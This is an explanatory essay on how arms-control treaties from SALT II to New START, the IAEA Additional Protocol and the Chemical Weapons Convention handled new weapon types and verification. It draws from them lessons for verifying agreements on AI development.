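Y is the explosive yield, and CEP is the radius within which half the warheads land. Halving the CEP multiplies K by four, the same gain as increasing the yield eightfold. Better guidance could therefore greatly improve a missile without making it a "new type". Ralph Earle, who helped negotiate SALT II, later called the rule "a gesture" towards the limits on quality that Washington had wanted.

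SALT II defined some weapons by function instead of measurements. Its definition of MIRVs covered devices "which may be developed in the future", and any later aircraft that could do a heavy bomber's job would count as one. Such definitions go out of date more slowly, but the two sides have to agree on what a weapon can do. They could not agree on the Soviet Backfire bomber, so Brezhnev promised Carter in writing not to give it the range to strike the United States. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) judged that temporary deployments of Backfires to Arctic bases were inconsistent with that promise.

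### The argument over the SS-25

The Soviet Union began testing the SS-24 in 1982 and declared it the one permitted new type. In early 1983 it started testing the single-warhead SS-25, which it described as a modernisation of the 1960s SS-13. The Reagan administration said the SS-25 had 50% more throw-weight than the SS-13 and was therefore a forbidden second new type. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986).

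The two sides had no agreed missile measurements, because SALT II's shared database listed only numbers of launchers and bombers. The Soviet Union would not disclose its missiles' specifications, so American analysts calculated them from observations of test flights and intercepted radio signals. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critical article in the CIA's files, reports that the analysts took about two years to size an earlier missile, the SS-19, and that their estimates of missile volume were uncertain by roughly 10%. A 5% change in diameter alone changes a missile's volume by about 10%, so an uncertainty that large could hide the whole permitted change.

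The SS-25 was not a close case if the American figures were anywhere near right. Suppose the analysts had put the old missile's throw-weight 10% too low and the new one's 10% too high. The true ratio would then be

1.5 × (0.9 ÷ 1.1) ≈ 1.23

That is still far above 1.05. Both estimates would have had to be wrong by almost 18%, in opposite directions, for the SS-25 to fall within the rule. Even so, Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* called the definition of a new type imprecise and reported that some analysts saw a possible loophole.

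The White House also argued that even if the SS-25 was an old type, it broke a different rule, which required the single warhead on such a missile to weigh at least half the throw-weight. A lighter warhead would leave room to add more warheads later.

Encryption made the dispute harder to settle. Test missiles send measurements called *telemetry* to their engineers by radio, often over 40 to 60 channels, and each side listened to the other's. SALT II allowed encryption unless it impeded verification. American officials conceded that deciding when it did was a "judgment call." They accused the Soviet Union of encrypting the SS-25's signals more heavily than any other missile's, while Moscow said it had stayed within the rules.

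Neither side could take the dispute to a court, and the US Senate never ratified SALT II. The treaty's rule on new missile types gave the United States grounds for a specific accusation about a qualitative change, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from deploying the SS-25. By June 1986, the Soviet Union had deployed 72 of them, and President Reagan had announced that the United States would exceed the treaty's numerical limits, citing Soviet violations.

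### START I made both sides hand over test data

The START I treaty of 1991 required each side to broadcast its telemetry during flight tests, with a few exceptions, and to send the other side recordings within 50 days. An outsider could not have interpreted the recordings alone, so the testing side also had to explain the data format and, for the measurements that mattered, the conversion into physical units. The recipient could also ask to acquire the right playback machine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* also describes a complaint procedure, in which the recipient had 45 days to object to an incomplete or unreadable tape and the sender had 30 days to explain or replace it.

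The most useful item was the *acceleration profile*, a record of how quickly the missile sped up in each part of its flight. Acceleration equals thrust divided by mass, so it rises when the missile releases a warhead and the thrust stays the same. In an invented example, the small engine that positions the warheads produces 2,000 newtons and pushes 1,000 kilograms, giving an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. When a 100-kilogram warhead comes off, the engine is pushing 900 kilograms and the acceleration rises to 2.22. An analyst could use such jumps to count the releases and work out the weight the missile was carrying.

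The exchange did not require either side to measure anything in particular, and for most channels each side could provide a label instead of a description. The treaty required enough data to check throw-weight and warhead releases, but not the missile's blueprints.

START I also gave a minimum number of warheads for many new missiles. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty* sets out the rule, which divides 40% of the throw-weight by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on that type and takes the next whole number below the result. A country therefore couldn't declare a single warhead on a missile that could obviously carry eight. In January 2006 Russia declared a throw-weight of 1,150 kilograms and six warheads for its new submarine missile, the Bulava, according to *Bulava has six warheads* (2006). If the rule applied to the Bulava, six was enough as long as the lightest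 warhead weighed at least about 66 kilograms:

0.4 × 1,150 ÷ 66 ≈ 6.97

Russia marked the throw-weight as subject to confirmation by flight tests. For each new type, the US State Department's *START Treaty Throw-Weight Protocol* required two tests announced in advance. The protocol's 40% rule was a formula for variations on known designs. If the missile's front section had "a fundamentally new design", the two sides had to agree on whether the rule applied at all.

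### New START gave each side a right to ask

New START, which took effect in 2011, relied less on test data. The two countries exchanged telemetry on at most five launches a year. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New START Annex on Telemetry*, a country could use any method to hide the signal from launches it did not plan to share. Under the treaty, the countries counted the warheads actually on deployed missiles and checked the counts through inspections, so they had less need to infer the numbers from flight data.

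Under Article V of New START, a country that believed "a new kind of strategic offensive arm is emerging" could raise the matter in a joint commission without proving that the weapon matched a definition. Raising it did not oblige the other country to stop building the weapon.

In March 2018 President Putin presented several new Russian weapons. Russia accepted that New START covered two of them: the Sarmat, a heavy ICBM, and the Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres towards its target after a rocket releases it. The Avangard rode on a type of ICBM that the treaty already counted, and Russia showed it to American inspectors in 2019. Russia said the treaty did not cover the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, or the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. American officials argued that both were new kinds of strategic arms. The treaty allowed the United States to raise the question but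 did not oblige Russia to agree, and the two countries never settled it. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

The Avangard was easy to include because it is launched on a missile the treaty already counted. A new AI method used in a very large training run is similar, since regulators at least know which company and which run to ask about. A method that needs neither a large run nor a well-known company is closer to the Poseidon, which didn't use anything the treaty already counted.

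### Declaring research before there is anything to count

After inspectors found Iraq's secret enrichment programme, governments wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency to look beyond declared stocks of nuclear material. The Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997, requires states to describe research on the nuclear fuel cycle "not involving nuclear material" and say where it takes place. States must therefore declare a laboratory working on new enrichment machines even before it handles any uranium. They must also report their fuel-cycle plans for the next ten years, including planned research.

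The protocol does not require states to report theoretical or basic scientific research. Its reporting duties are stricter for work that the state funds, authorises or controls than for private work. States must make every reasonable effort to supply information about private research, but only in a few sensitive fields, including enrichment.

South Korea's case shows how the duty can work. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, it told the agency that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers four years earlier. The experiments used nuclear material, so South Korea should have reported them under the older rules anyway. It disclosed them after the new duty made it review its laboratories' past work.

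A government determined to hide a programme can still leave it out of its declaration. But inspectors who find an undeclared laboratory have evidence of a violation, even if they find no uranium and cannot yet tell how well the method works.

### Banning a purpose instead of a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans toxic chemicals unless a state intends them for permitted purposes and their types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the *general-purpose criterion*. It covers nerve agents invented after the convention was written, but still allows factories to make poisonous chemicals for ordinary industrial use.

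The convention also has lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine much of what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. None of the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed, was on the schedules when the convention took effect, although Vil Mirzayanov, one of the chemists involved, had revealed the programme in 1992. In 2013 the scientific advisers to the organisation that runs the convention said they did not have enough information to comment on Novichoks. The members agreed to list them in November 2019, more than a year after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, and the change took effect in June 2020.

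The Chemical Weapons Convention had always banned the use of Novichoks as weapons, but much of its verification relied on a list of chemicals that did not include them. When a ban is based on purpose, drafters don't have to predict new chemicals, but inspectors still need a way to find them.

### What AI proposals borrow from these treaties

*Governing Dual-Use Technologies* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) examines nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements for lessons about AI, including how agreements adapt to technical change. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Mauricio Baker, 2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, the problems of checking an AI agreement could become no worse than those that nuclear inspectors had managed. Its argument mainly concerns AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips, which are among the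 easiest things to count.

Each treaty mechanism has a rough counterpart in AI policy, though most people who proposed them were not copying a treaty.

| Device | What it can catch | What gets past it | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured tolerance (SALT II) | A larger or differently built missile | Better accuracy; changes smaller than the measurement error | Company rules that called for new tests after a fourfold or sixfold rise in effective compute |
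| Compelled test data (START I) | Throw-weight and warhead releases | Anything the tester didn't measure or explain | Training records that inspectors can rerun; Redwood's proposed reports on architecture |
| Right to raise a question (New START) | A suspicious design that fits no definition | A weapon whose owner refuses to discuss limits | Alerts from the EU's scientific panel |
| Declared research (Additional Protocol) | A programme that has no material yet | Basic research; deliberate concealment | The six-month development plans in the EU's code |
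| Purpose-based ban (Chemical Weapons Convention) | A weapon nobody had invented when the rule was written | Unlisted chemicals, in routine checks | The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities |

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes the closest equivalent to an exchange of telemetry. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the data and settings it used. Inspectors could then rerun parts of the training to check that the record produced the saved copies. A false record would be hard to pass off, but inspectors would learn the training method, which companies want to keep secret. START I's negotiators could ask for acceleration and leave most of the missile's design private, whereas nobody has found a comparable number for training methods. Redwood's measure of how much a model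 can compute between readable outputs is one candidate, but it covers only part of the architecture.

The SS-25 dispute suggests that AI rules need agreed figures for existing models before they can be of much use in judging new ones. Outsiders could not check OpenAI's comparison of Astra's depth with GPT-4's because neither figure was public. A regulator could ask each company to deposit such figures now, under seal if necessary, and use them to check any later claim that a successor is "ordinary".

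### Where the comparison breaks down

A country can't test a long-range missile without launching it, and its rivals can watch. It usually needs many test flights, which give them several chances to measure the missile. Analysts could estimate the SS-25's throw-weight without Soviet help. A new training method may leave no trace outside the building where a company tests it, and analysts could not estimate its effect by watching a data centre.

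The size of a change is a poorer guide to its importance in software than in missiles. A missile with 50% more throw-weight can carry a 50% heavier payload, whatever its designers intended. A few changed lines of training code might greatly increase a model's capability, while a complete redesign might not improve it at all. A "5% rule" for architecture would therefore miss important changes and flag many trivial ones.

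AI also develops faster than missiles did. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25 about two years after its first test, while a leading AI company may replace its best model several times in two years. Under START I, a country could take 125 days to get an answer about a faulty tape: 50 to receive the tape, 45 to find the fault and 30 to get the reply. That delay was tolerable for a missile that would stay in service for decades. The nuclear treaties were also between two governments that each controlled its own arsenal, whereas most AI developers are private companies, and anyone who steals or downloads a finished model can copy it without building anything.

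American analysts could not launch a Soviet SS-25 themselves, but an AI developer can let an evaluator run its model thousands of times in an afternoon. Such tests directly measure what the model can do, without requiring an acceleration profile or a definition of a new type. They do require access to the right model, including unreleased versions, so an AI agreement may need a duty to declare models in development even more than a rule about how much they differ.
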